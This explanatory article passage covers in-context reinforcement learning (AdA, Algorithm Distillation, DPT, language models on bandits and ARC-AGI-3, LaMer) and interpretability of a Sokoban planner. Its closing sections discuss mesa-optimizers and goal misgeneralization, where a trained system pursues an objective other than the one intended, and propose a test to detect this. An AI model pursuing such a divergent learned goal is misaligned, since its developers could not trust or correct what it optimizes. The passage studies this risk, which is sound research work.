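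Some evidence is hard to reconcile with gradient descent on the examples. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, replacing the correct labels with random ones often reduces a model's performance only modestly, but a model that fit a rule to the labels should become much less accurate. The examples may mainly show the model the format and the set of possible labels. Yin and Steinhardt compared attention heads across several language models and found that larger models depend mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Induction heads may form earlier in training and help function-vector heads develop.

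The evidence for literal gradient descent comes mainly from small networks on regression problems. In large language models, the evidence points more towards recognising a task and applying an ability the model already has. A model could use different procedures for different prompts, so one experiment can't settle the question for all in-context learning.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests the Bayesian account using sequences from a process that moves between hidden states, each of which affects the symbols it produces. Predicting the next symbol well requires a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The possible belief states form a characteristic shape, which the study looks for in the language model's activity. The hypothesis is that the model works out which process produced the sequence while also tracking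 the hidden state. Finding the shape would show that the model's activity contains this information, but showing that the model uses it to predict would require an intervention.

Mikulik and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained by reward can behave like ideal Bayesian agents without storing the same information. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) used their translation test on two-lever bandit problems to test whether extra training could reduce this difference. Agents that also learned to predict what comes next had memory states closer to those of an ideal agent than ordinary RL² agents did, in both directions of translation. AdA also learns to make predictions, but only of reward, value and its own action probabilities, so this result doesn't show how close its memory is to an ideal belief.

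### Temporal-difference errors

PLR scores AdA's tasks by the size of the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the error in AdA's value predictions. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from this error by raising an estimate when outcomes are better than predicted and lowering it when they are worse. AdA's training program calculates the error. The question here is whether a network with fixed weights can compute such errors internally and learn from them.

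*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for temporal difference (TD) errors in a language model trained only on text. The model was given a two-step choice task, a small grid world and a graph prediction task. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features tracked the TD errors that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents calculated on the same tasks.

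This match between internal activity and a known signal is stronger evidence than matching choices would be, but it is still only a correlation. A feature that simply responds to surprise would also rise when a reward was unexpectedly large, so the important test is whether changing the feature changes the model's later choices as a different TD error would.

Networks trained by reward don't necessarily learn from TD errors within a task. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compared a meta-trained Transformer with two Q-learning agents, which learn the value of each action from TD errors. All three had the same record of earlier moves. The Transformer did better, and it often went straight to the reward after encountering it once. Even when its record contained only a roundabout route, it could take the shortest one, often through places it hadn't visited.

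An agent that only replayed its earlier route couldn't do this, and ordinary Q-learning has no learned values for unvisited places. The Transformer must have used something it had learned about how its environments are laid out, but these results don't identify the procedure it used. AdA's refinement of a solution over several trials could have a similar explanation, although a better memory of one route might be enough.

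### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence about how agents trained by reward work internally comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied a recurrent design called DRC, which processes each position three times before moving. Unlike MuZero, DRC has no model of the game to search with. It learned to choose moves directly through reinforcement learning.

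Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the agent's activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't extract from the picture.

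Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. Over successive computations, the agent extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one example, it started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The team then steered the agent into following other plans by editing its internal activity. The agent began to plan in this way at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computation.

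Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured the effect of such edits on difficult puzzles. Their probes for box movements were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They tested four kinds of probe and, for each, edited the activity until the probe's output changed. The table shows how often the agent's actions then matched the new output. The prediction score is an F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections and is 100 for a perfect probe.

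| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but changing the activity it read had almost no effect on the agent. The activity contained the information, but the agent didn't seem to use it in that form to choose its moves. The plan for the boxes did guide the agent. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

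The average effect was only about 49%, partly because many edits were for pushes that would get the box stuck, which the agent tended not to make. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a square as a success if the edit worked for any of the other three directions. The team also edited only the square where the box was, so the rest of the stored plan contradicted the change. The average therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored its box plan half the time.

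When the team gave the agent extra computation by making it wait six steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels, and the plan that the probes read became longer and more accurate. The agent also learned to give itself more time to compute by walking in circles before a risky push. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

The two groups describe the agent's procedure differently. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search from both ends at once, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that the agent represented the value of each plan, and its need for extra time didn't match how much work a standard search algorithm had to do. They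 conclude with low confidence that it refines a single plan using learned rules of thumb. The edits established that the agent has a plan and uses it, but not how it picks one plan over another.

AdA would be harder to study in this way. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, while single-agent AdA has 353 million. The Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about a given square, whereas AdA compresses each camera image into a single vector. Sokoban's rules are the same in every puzzle and the agent sees the whole board, while AdA has to discover many of a task's rules before it can plan with them.

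The closest case to AdA in size is VPT, a Minecraft-playing Transformer with about 250 million parameters, later trained further with rewards. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) applied methods designed for language models to it. According to the study, researchers must recreate both the surroundings and the agent's earlier actions to reproduce a behaviour, and methods for interpreting images often fail on agents that learn from pixels. VPT can complete tasks that take 3 to 10 minutes with only six seconds of memory. One likely reason is that its progress is preserved in the world, since a block it has placed stays where it is. AdA can't rely on this between trials, because the world resets.

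## Language models given the same kind of problem

AdA and a language model can both learn from what is in memory while their weights stay fixed, but they acquire this ability very differently. The table compares AdA with a pretrained language model, meaning one trained only to predict text.

| | AdA | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward while the goal holds, plus a teacher's action probabilities early in training | The next piece of text in a document |
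| Who chooses the data | AdA's own actions produce it, on tasks that a curriculum selects | People wrote the text, and developers selected it before training |
| What the memory holds | Images, actions and rewards from recent trials | The prompt and the text the model has written since |
| Whether exploration is ever rewarded | Yes, if it leads to more reward soon enough for the discount | No, because the model doesn't act during training |
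| Prior knowledge | XLand's objects, predicates and physics | Much of what people have written, including how to run experiments |

The biggest difference is in exploration. During pretraining, a language model never takes an action and observes the result. Its training text can still teach it something about exploration, because people write about experiments, games and bandit algorithms, but that doesn't guarantee that it will explore when it has to collect its own evidence. When AdA received a demonstration in its first trial, it was in the position of a language model with examples in its prompt.

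Most language models in use today have had more training after pretraining, usually including reinforcement learning. The right-hand column describes only pretraining.

### Learning from recordings of other learners

A network can also learn to predict the actions of agents that are themselves learning. Its training signal is then like a language model's, but its problems are like AdA's. Three months before AdA appeared, another DeepMind team, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this in two steps:

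1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks. They saved everything each agent observed, did and received, from its first clumsy trials to its last good ones.
2. They trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these recordings from a stretch of history that covered several trials.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t\,\big|\,h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\big),$$

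where $n$ is the task, $h_{t-1}$ is the recorded history, $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action that the recorded agent took next. The loss is small when the network gives that action a high probability. Language models train on the same loss, with pieces of text in place of actions.

Suppose a recording shows an agent reaching its goal in 18 steps, then 15, then 12. The network predicts the agent's actions in the fourth trial better if it continues the trend than if it copies the third trial. On a new task, the network's memory fills with its own trials, and it acts by predicting what a slightly better agent would do next. If this works, its performance improves although its weights don't change.

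As a control, the team trained a second Transformer in the same way on recordings of experts, which had already mastered their tasks, so the recordings show good play but no improvement. They called this expert distillation.

One test was a bandit problem with ten levers and 100 pulls. The recordings came from UCB, a standard algorithm that favors levers that have given high rewards or have had few tries. In training, the better levers had odd numbers 95% of the time, and in testing they had even numbers 95% of the time. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed problem. RL² learned problems like those in training but not the reversed ones, probably because it trains on reward, and an agent that tries odd levers first gets more reward in training. UCB starts every task with no preference among the levers, so a network that imitates it is less likely to learn to favor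 odd ones.

The other tests required the agent to find something invisible. In Dark Room, the agent moves on a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps. It knows its own position but can locate the goal only through reward. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives a reward once per trial. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them occurred in training. In Watermaze, the agent looks for a hidden platform in a 3D world, using images of the same size as AdA's.

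In all of these environments, the Transformer earned more reward as its memory filled, whereas expert distillation failed to learn in most of them. The team used RL², trained for a billion steps, as an approximate upper limit on performance. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

The Transformer also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it imitated. One reason is that the original algorithm spread its experience over many copies running in parallel (100 in the dark rooms). The copies improved together, but the Transformer learned from the record of one copy at a time. The team could also speed up learning by keeping only every tenth trial of a recording. Each remaining trial then improved on the one before by about as much as ten trials had originally, so the network learned to improve in bigger steps. *A Survey of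 In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Kirsch and colleagues in which the rate of improvement in the recordings directly affected how quickly the trained agent improved on new tasks.

Memory length mattered here too. The Transformer first showed signs of learning when its memory covered about one trial, and it needed a memory of two to four trials to become nearly optimal.

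### A simple rule that could explain the results

Some readers took Algorithm Distillation as evidence that a Transformer had learned a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Sam Marks argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, that the tasks were too similar to each other and too simple to show this.

Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and the goal stays in the same place from trial to trial. An agent could therefore do well with a simple rule. If a trial in its memory ended in reward, it goes to where that trial ended, and otherwise it moves around more or less at random. Marks suspected that the Transformer had learned roughly this rule, along with a tendency to act as incompetently as the agent in its memory. The result on memory length fits his suspicion, since the rule needs a record of only one successful trial.

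Both networks had several trials in memory, so Marks had to explain why expert distillation failed. He replied that expert recordings contain only successes, so a network trained on them never sees a trial without reward and can't learn to react to one. He guessed that it picks a goal position it knows from training and goes there in every trial, whatever happens.

His rule explains the bandit result less convincingly. Levers pay out at random, so one reward doesn't identify the best lever, and the agent has to compare several over many pulls. But the bandit was the simplest problem in the paper, and UCB takes only a few lines of code.

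Marks also said he would change his mind if an agent trained on Dark Room could use its memory to learn a clearly different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a general algorithm. Moeini and colleagues list one result of roughly this kind. After Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, it could balance a pole on a cart. They had randomly scrambled the observations and actions during training, which probably forced the network to work out again in each task what its inputs and actions meant.

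The objection applies less to AdA than to Algorithm Distillation. AdA could do better in later trials by returning to where it succeeded before, but it first has to find a success among many possible combinations of objects, some of which destroy the objects it needs. A weaker version of the objection still applies, because the rules in AdA's test tasks have the same form as those in training.

One reply to the post predicts that learning in memory will add little to what AI systems can do, compared with learning in the weights. The memory holds only a few trials, so an agent in a large and partly random environment would lose its evidence before it had enough to learn from. This limit constrained the dark-room agents and also affected AdA, whose smaller agents improved when they had longer memories and more training trials.

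### Predicting the best action

Algorithm Distillation needs recordings of agents improving. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), receives the current state and recorded interactions with the task, which can come from random play. It learns to predict the best action in that state. Training therefore requires knowing the best action in every training task.

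This training can produce exploration, though it isn't designed to, because the network is uncertain about the answer. In "3 spheres jumbled", the best prediction is the posterior described earlier, which is 1/3 for each sphere at first and 1/2 for each of the other two once the left one has failed. If the agent picks its action at random according to these probabilities, it tries a sphere, rules it out if it fails, and moves on to another. This is Thompson sampling, which Ortega and colleagues had expected from agents that imitate experts who know the task.

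Lee and colleagues trained DPT on problems with five levers whose average payouts varied at random, using records of up to 500 pulls. On new problems, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling, and it still did well when the payouts were more or less noisy than in training. In another experiment, a hidden formula related the levers' payouts. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use this relationship, but DPT learned to use it. It clearly outperformed that version of Thompson sampling and came close to a method that had the relevant features of each lever from the start.

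They also trained DPT on a 10 by 10 version of Dark Room and tested it on 20 unseen goals. Given records of random play that had earned an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. If the record contained the goal, DPT went straight to it. Algorithm Distillation earned less from random records because it learns to play somewhat better than the agent in its memory, not as well as possible. When the agents had to collect their own experience, DPT learned faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with more reward than RL². Marks's objection applies here too, since going straight to a recorded goal is the simple rule he described.

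The team showed that DPT doesn't need perfect answers in training. It did about as well when they trained a separate agent on each of 80 tasks and used those agents' actions as the labels.

### Testing the link to Thompson sampling

Lee and colleagues also proved that if the network fits its training data perfectly, DPT behaves identically to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. The proof uses a slightly different training procedure for tasks with several steps. Real networks don't fit perfectly, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained networks behave this way, using two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

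The first is that only the relevant totals matter. In a simple bandit problem, these are the number of pulls of each lever and the total reward from each. The team therefore changed the records without changing these totals, for example by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward. A posterior sampler would give the same action probabilities for the changed records as for the originals.

The second property concerns the network's expectations about its own future. In "3 spheres jumbled", an ideal player that is about to try the left sphere gives the middle one a probability of 1/3. If the left sphere works, that probability falls to 0, and if not, it rises to 1/2. The average over both outcomes is

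$$\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13,$$

the same as before. The player can't expect in advance to change its mind in a particular direction, because if it did, it should have changed its mind already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. To check it, Chen and colleagues needed networks that predict rewards as well as actions, so they added this ability in two variants of DPT. They let each variant continue a record with its own predictions 5,000 times and compared the average of the later probabilities with the starting ones.

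DPT and both variants failed the first test in every setting. The variants also failed the second in all but two settings. A version without information about the order of events passed the sorting test by design, but failed when the team replaced each lever's rewards with other values that had the same total.

With 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic difference produces a tiny p-value, so these results don't show that the differences were large. A sorted record is also unlike anything in training, so a network could mishandle it while staying close to posterior sampling on ordinary records. But one variant earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling in one kind of problem and still failed the tests. Earning the same reward as an ideal method is therefore weak evidence that a network uses that method.

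### Language models and levers

Algorithm Distillation and DPT train on data that shows good choices, so we can't learn from them whether an ordinary language model would explore. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues made this point in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) before testing language models directly.

Moeini and colleagues reply that the criticism doesn't apply to networks that learn from reward. Such networks are trained only to produce good actions, so if one uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally, that algorithm developed during training. AdA is one of these networks, although one passage of their survey describes its training as supervised. A table in the same survey correctly lists its training method as Muesli, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. AdA also imitated a teacher for part of its training, but the teacher had itself learned from reward.

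Krishnamurthy and colleagues described a bandit problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in a prompt and asked which of five buttons to press. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. After each press, the result went into the next prompt, so the text served as the model's memory.

The team designed 32 versions of the prompt. Some hinted that the model should balance trying new buttons with using good ones. Some listed every past press, while others gave only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Some asked the model to reason in writing before answering. The team also varied the randomness of the model's answers.

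Rewards were too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones in runs of 100 presses, and longer runs cost too much, so the team looked for signs that a model had stopped exploring. The main sign was that the model never pressed the best button again after some point in the run.

To see why this happens, suppose a player presses each of the five buttons once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. With probability 0.4, the best button pays nothing on its first press, so its average is zero. With probability $1-0.6^4\approx0.87$, at least one of the other four pays on its first press, so its average stays above zero. Both happen in about 35% of runs, and the player then never returns to the best button.

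GPT-4 with the simplest prompt did something similar in more than 60% of its 500-press runs. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all buttons about equally often and never settling on one. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of past results and written reasoning, and the same prompt failed without the summary.

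The summary contains exactly the totals that an ideal player needs. GPT-4 could apparently choose well when someone else had condensed the history, but it couldn't reliably condense it itself. In XLand, which events matter depends on the hidden rules, so nobody could write such a summary in advance, and AdA has to learn through training what to keep.

All three models date from 2023, and their developers had trained them further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predicting text. Later studies found similar weaknesses. *EVOLvE* (2024) introduced a set of bandit tests called BanditBench and found that language models struggled with only the raw history but did considerably better with support while they were choosing. The study also trained models on examples of a good algorithm at work, much as Algorithm Distillation does. Smaller models with this help outperformed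 larger ones without it but still fell short of the best algorithms. In mid-2025, the related-work section of *Reward Is Enough* (2025) still described language models as uncompetitive with standard algorithms on bandit problems. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these results may not hold for the newest ones.

### Games without instructions

More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), players of the new games get no instructions and have to find out what their actions do, work out the goal from sparse feedback, and plan several moves ahead. Each game has a series of levels, so what a player learns on one can help on the next.

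This is close to AdA's situation but harder in one respect, because ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover their goal, while AdA always receives a description of its goal. According to the organisation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the scoring is meant to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. A low score can therefore reflect wasteful play as well as failure.

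People can solve every environment. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that AI systems struggled in March 2026 without extensive outside support. The foundation published the later scores in two posts, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
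| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so it gives the fairer comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that manage what stays in the model's context, the text and data it can use at a given moment. The same model's scores with the two harnesses differed by 37 points on the same day. As with the summary in the button experiment, performance depended heavily on how something outside the model organised its memory.

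These scores show that at least some language models can learn an unfamiliar game by acting in it. But they don't show that the ability comes from predicting text, because current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, possibly on tasks that resemble these games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even the earlier static puzzles became easier to overfit as training data targeted them. To measure what pretraining contributes, researchers could test a model before and after its reinforcement learning, using the same games and harness.

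Solving a level also doesn't prove that a player understood its rules, because plain search can solve many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that kept track of the game states it had reached and explored them systematically, prioritizing some actions over others. On a six-game preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language-model agents of the time. Counting actions helps with this problem, much as XLand's short trials do, because a search that tries everything uses far more actions than a player who understands the game.

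### Training language models across attempts

If language models explore badly because nothing in pretraining rewards exploration, one remedy is to reward it. A first approach is to train a model to imitate exploration. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues describe an example, *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), as training a model offline on recorded play from many environments so that it picks up exploration strategies. They argue that models trained this way only imitate exploration and don't practise it.

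Their own method, LaMer, uses the idea behind AdA. A language model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The record of the attempt and the reflection both go into the prompt for the next attempt, which starts again from the same state. Once an attempt succeeds, the series ends. (Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode and the series a trial, the reverse of AdA's terms.)

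Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights, and it gives each action credit for later attempts as well as the current one:

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt $m$. The discount between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, is 0.6. If the first attempt fails and the second earns a reward of 1, the actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give them none. The reflection also gets credit from the reward of the next attempt.

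To see how the discount affects exploration, compare two made-up strategies. One always tries the approach that looks most promising and succeeds in 30% of attempts. The other spends part of its first attempt gathering information, so it succeeds only 20% of the time at first and 50% of the time in each later attempt. With a reward of 1 for success, and ignoring the discount within attempts, their expected totals are

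$$\begin{aligned}
\text{promising approach:}\quad & 0.3+0.6\cdot0.7\cdot0.3+0.36\cdot0.49\cdot0.3\approx0.48\\
\text{gather information:}\quad & 0.2+0.6\cdot0.8\cdot0.5+0.36\cdot0.40\cdot0.5\approx0.51
\end{aligned}$$

Gathering information scores slightly higher with a discount of 0.6. With a discount of 0.3, it would score lower, at 0.34 against 0.38. Like MAGE, LaMer uses a separate discount between attempts, so long attempts don't reduce the value of later rewards to almost nothing, as they can under AdA's single discount.

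Jiang and colleagues tested their method, LaMer, with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on several text-based tasks, including Sokoban, the logic game MineSweeper, and Webshop, a simulated online store. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three, for some of the methods they compared with LaMer. PPO and RLOO are ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Reflexion asks the model to reflect on its failures but doesn't train it.

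| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no training | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| PPO | 12.5 → 16.8 | 29.7 → 35.5 | 53.1 → 54.9 |
| RLOO | 13.5 → 18.8 | 48.8 → 51.6 | 67.6 → 69.1 |

Reflecting on failures barely helped the untrained model. A small language model can evidently write a reflection without being able to use it. Ordinary reinforcement learning greatly raised the success rate on the first attempt, but later attempts added little. If the RLOO-trained model's three attempts at MineSweeper had succeeded independently, it would have solved $1-0.512^3\approx87\%$ of the tasks instead of 52%. Some of that gap must come from tasks that are too hard for the model, but the rest suggests that it tends to repeat the same mistakes.

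LaMer's success rates were higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on Webshop. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each weight update, which LaMer grouped into eight series of three. LaMer's agent also played MineSweeper in more varied ways than the ordinary agent. Jiang and colleagues report that it did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks too.

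Exploration can't explain all of the improvement, because nothing in Sokoban is hidden from the player. The model may have improved at Sokoban by learning to avoid a push that had already ruined a puzzle.

LaMer's training objective is close to AdA's, but its starting point is very different. AdA's network started with random weights and needed billions of steps with a teacher before it could use its memory well. Qwen3-4B could already read a description of a failed attempt and only had to learn to act on it. Part of its memory is its own written conclusions, so people can more easily see what it took from an attempt, although its next action may also depend on other things in the prompt.

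## Whether the agent contains a learned optimizer

Whether AdA learns a task by optimizing something inside its network depends on what counts as an optimizer.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. For AdA, the base optimizer's objective, or base objective, is the discounted reward over an episode, which the designers chose. If AdA's network is a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective is whatever its own search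 uses to score options. Nobody specifies this objective, and training keeps it as long as it leads to high reward on the training tasks.

The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. AdA's rising scores could likewise come from rules that the outer loop found and stored in the weights. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why his team didn't define optimizers by their behaviour. They wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is difficult "if you don’t know what an optimizer looks like".

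In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought the memory-based meta-RL of Duan, Wang and their colleagues came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing research. AdA uses the same method at a much larger scale. But Duan's and Wang's teams inferred in 2016 that their agents had an internal learning procedure because the agents succeeded on varied tasks. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, success alone can't show that a network is an optimizer.

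### Does AdA search?

The main reason to expect search is the variety of AdA's training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model in which training has a total optimization effort $P$ to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend the effort on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that does an amount of work $x$ by itself in whatever situation it meets. Building such a network costs $f(x)$. The best choice is

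$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because training spreads its optimization over more situations. The second doesn't, because the network can apply all its own work to the current situation. Suppose $P=1{,}000$, $f(x)=100x$, and the network can do at most 5 units of work. With 10 situations, a network that does no work of its own gets 100 units of optimization per situation, and one that does 5 units gets 55. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 5.5.

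AdA's training pool contains 500,000 games, so under the model, training seems more likely to produce a network that does its own optimization. However, the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, and AdA's games share objects, predicates and a format for their rules. Tuning that helps with one game probably helps with thousands of others, so the effective $N$ is much smaller.

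Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory and large networks to favour mesa-optimizers. A network with memory can save intermediate results and continue a computation at the next step, and a large one can represent more kinds of algorithm. AdA has both. However, training changes the weights in small steps that each have to improve the score. A search procedure might give no benefit until most of it is in place, so training may never produce one.

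The definition requires search inside the network, which means comparing options before acting on one of them. AdA's exploration and refinement fit the idea of search, as does the long adaptation of its smaller versions, but AdA does this searching in the world, by trying things and seeing what happens. A fixed rule such as "if that failed, try something new, and if it worked, do it again" produces plenty of this kind of search without any internal comparison. AdA could follow a sophisticated version of this rule and explore just as it does in the recordings.

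The network contains something like an explicit objective, because its value head predicts the reward still to come. During training, the learner compares actions by their predicted value, a small search that the designers built in. AdA doesn't run this search during a task. If it compares plans while it plays, the comparison happens in the Transformer, in a form learned through the outer training loop.

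The case against search rests mostly on a lack of evidence for it. AdA may instead be recognising familiar kinds of rules, and nobody seems to have looked inside its network for plans. In the trial-count test, AdA showed no sign of giving up early reward for information. This is weak evidence against search, because steep discounting of future reward, which AdA uses, could make a careful planner behave the same way. The test is better evidence of how far ahead AdA takes reward into account than of whether it compares options.

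The Sokoban agent is the best reason to take the possibility seriously, because it learned from reward to form plans that guide its moves. However, researchers disagree about whether it compares those plans by value, as the definition requires.

### Optimizers that people build deliberately

Some networks contain an optimizer because their designers built it in. In MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues gave each attention layer a solver that fits a linear model to the layer's inputs. The solver minimizes a sum of squared errors, which gives recent items more weight when the layer forgets old ones. It can stop once its answer is accurate enough, so it uses more computation on some sequences than on others.

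MesaNet therefore searches for options that score well on a known objective. But that objective measures only how well some numbers inside the network predict others, and does not favour one state of the world over another. The same is true of the small Transformers that learned to do gradient descent on examples in their input. They are evidence that training can produce an optimizer, but not that it produces an agent with a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and methods carry over to the real world.

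They also distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which people deliberately train a system to improve the training of other systems. One form of it is a learned update rule, which replaces all or part of the gradient-descent formula with something found by training. Hubinger and colleagues cite an early example by Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). The three designs put learning in different places:

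| | AdA | MesaNet | Learned update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learns during a new task | The contents of memory | A linear model in each layer's memory | The weights of the network that does the task |
| Where the learning procedure came from | Reward and a teacher | Its designers wrote it | Training, at the designers' request |
| What the procedure optimizes | Unknown, if it optimizes anything | Squared error on its own inputs | In the simplest case, a loss that the developers specify |
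| What remains when memory is cleared | Nothing about the task | Nothing about the sequence | Everything, because it is in the weights |

A developer who uses a learned update rule can save the weights before and after each update, test both versions, and restore the earlier one. AdA's weights don't change when it learns a task, so comparing them can't show what it learned.

### Two descriptions of success

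If AdA does search, its search may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The two objectives lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective pseudo-aligned if it matches the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

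AdA is unusual because its input includes both a code for the goal, such as "hold a black cube", and the reward from the previous step. The bandit agents of 2016 had only the reward, and a language model that follows written instructions often has only the instructions. In XLand 2.0, the environment gives reward if and only if the stated goal holds, so the goal and the reward agreed throughout AdA's 100 billion steps of training. Training therefore did not favour an agent that follows one over an agent that follows the other.

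This question doesn't depend on AdA being a mesa-optimizer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the broader idea of internally represented goals, which include both explicit learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) go further and define goals by behaviour alone. They consider a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if the system performs that task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but pursues another goal. They treat mesa-optimization as a special case of it.

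### A test where goal and reward disagree

To find out which description AdA follows, researchers would have to break the link between them. Bauer and colleagues score AdA on tasks where the link holds, so their results can't separate the two. A suitable test could work like this:

1. A small flat room contains a black cube and a yellow sphere, both within easy reach. There are no production rules.
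2. The stated goal is to hold the black cube, but the environment pays only for holding the yellow sphere.
3. In the first trial, a tester controls the avatar, as in the demonstration experiments. The tester holds the cube for a few seconds, which earns nothing, and then the sphere, which earns reward. AdA's memory now contains the evidence that it needs.
4. AdA plays the next five trials alone. The episode has six trials in total, which is within the range it trained on.
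5. The researchers repeat the test with the objects' roles and positions swapped, so that a preference for one colour or side can't explain the result.

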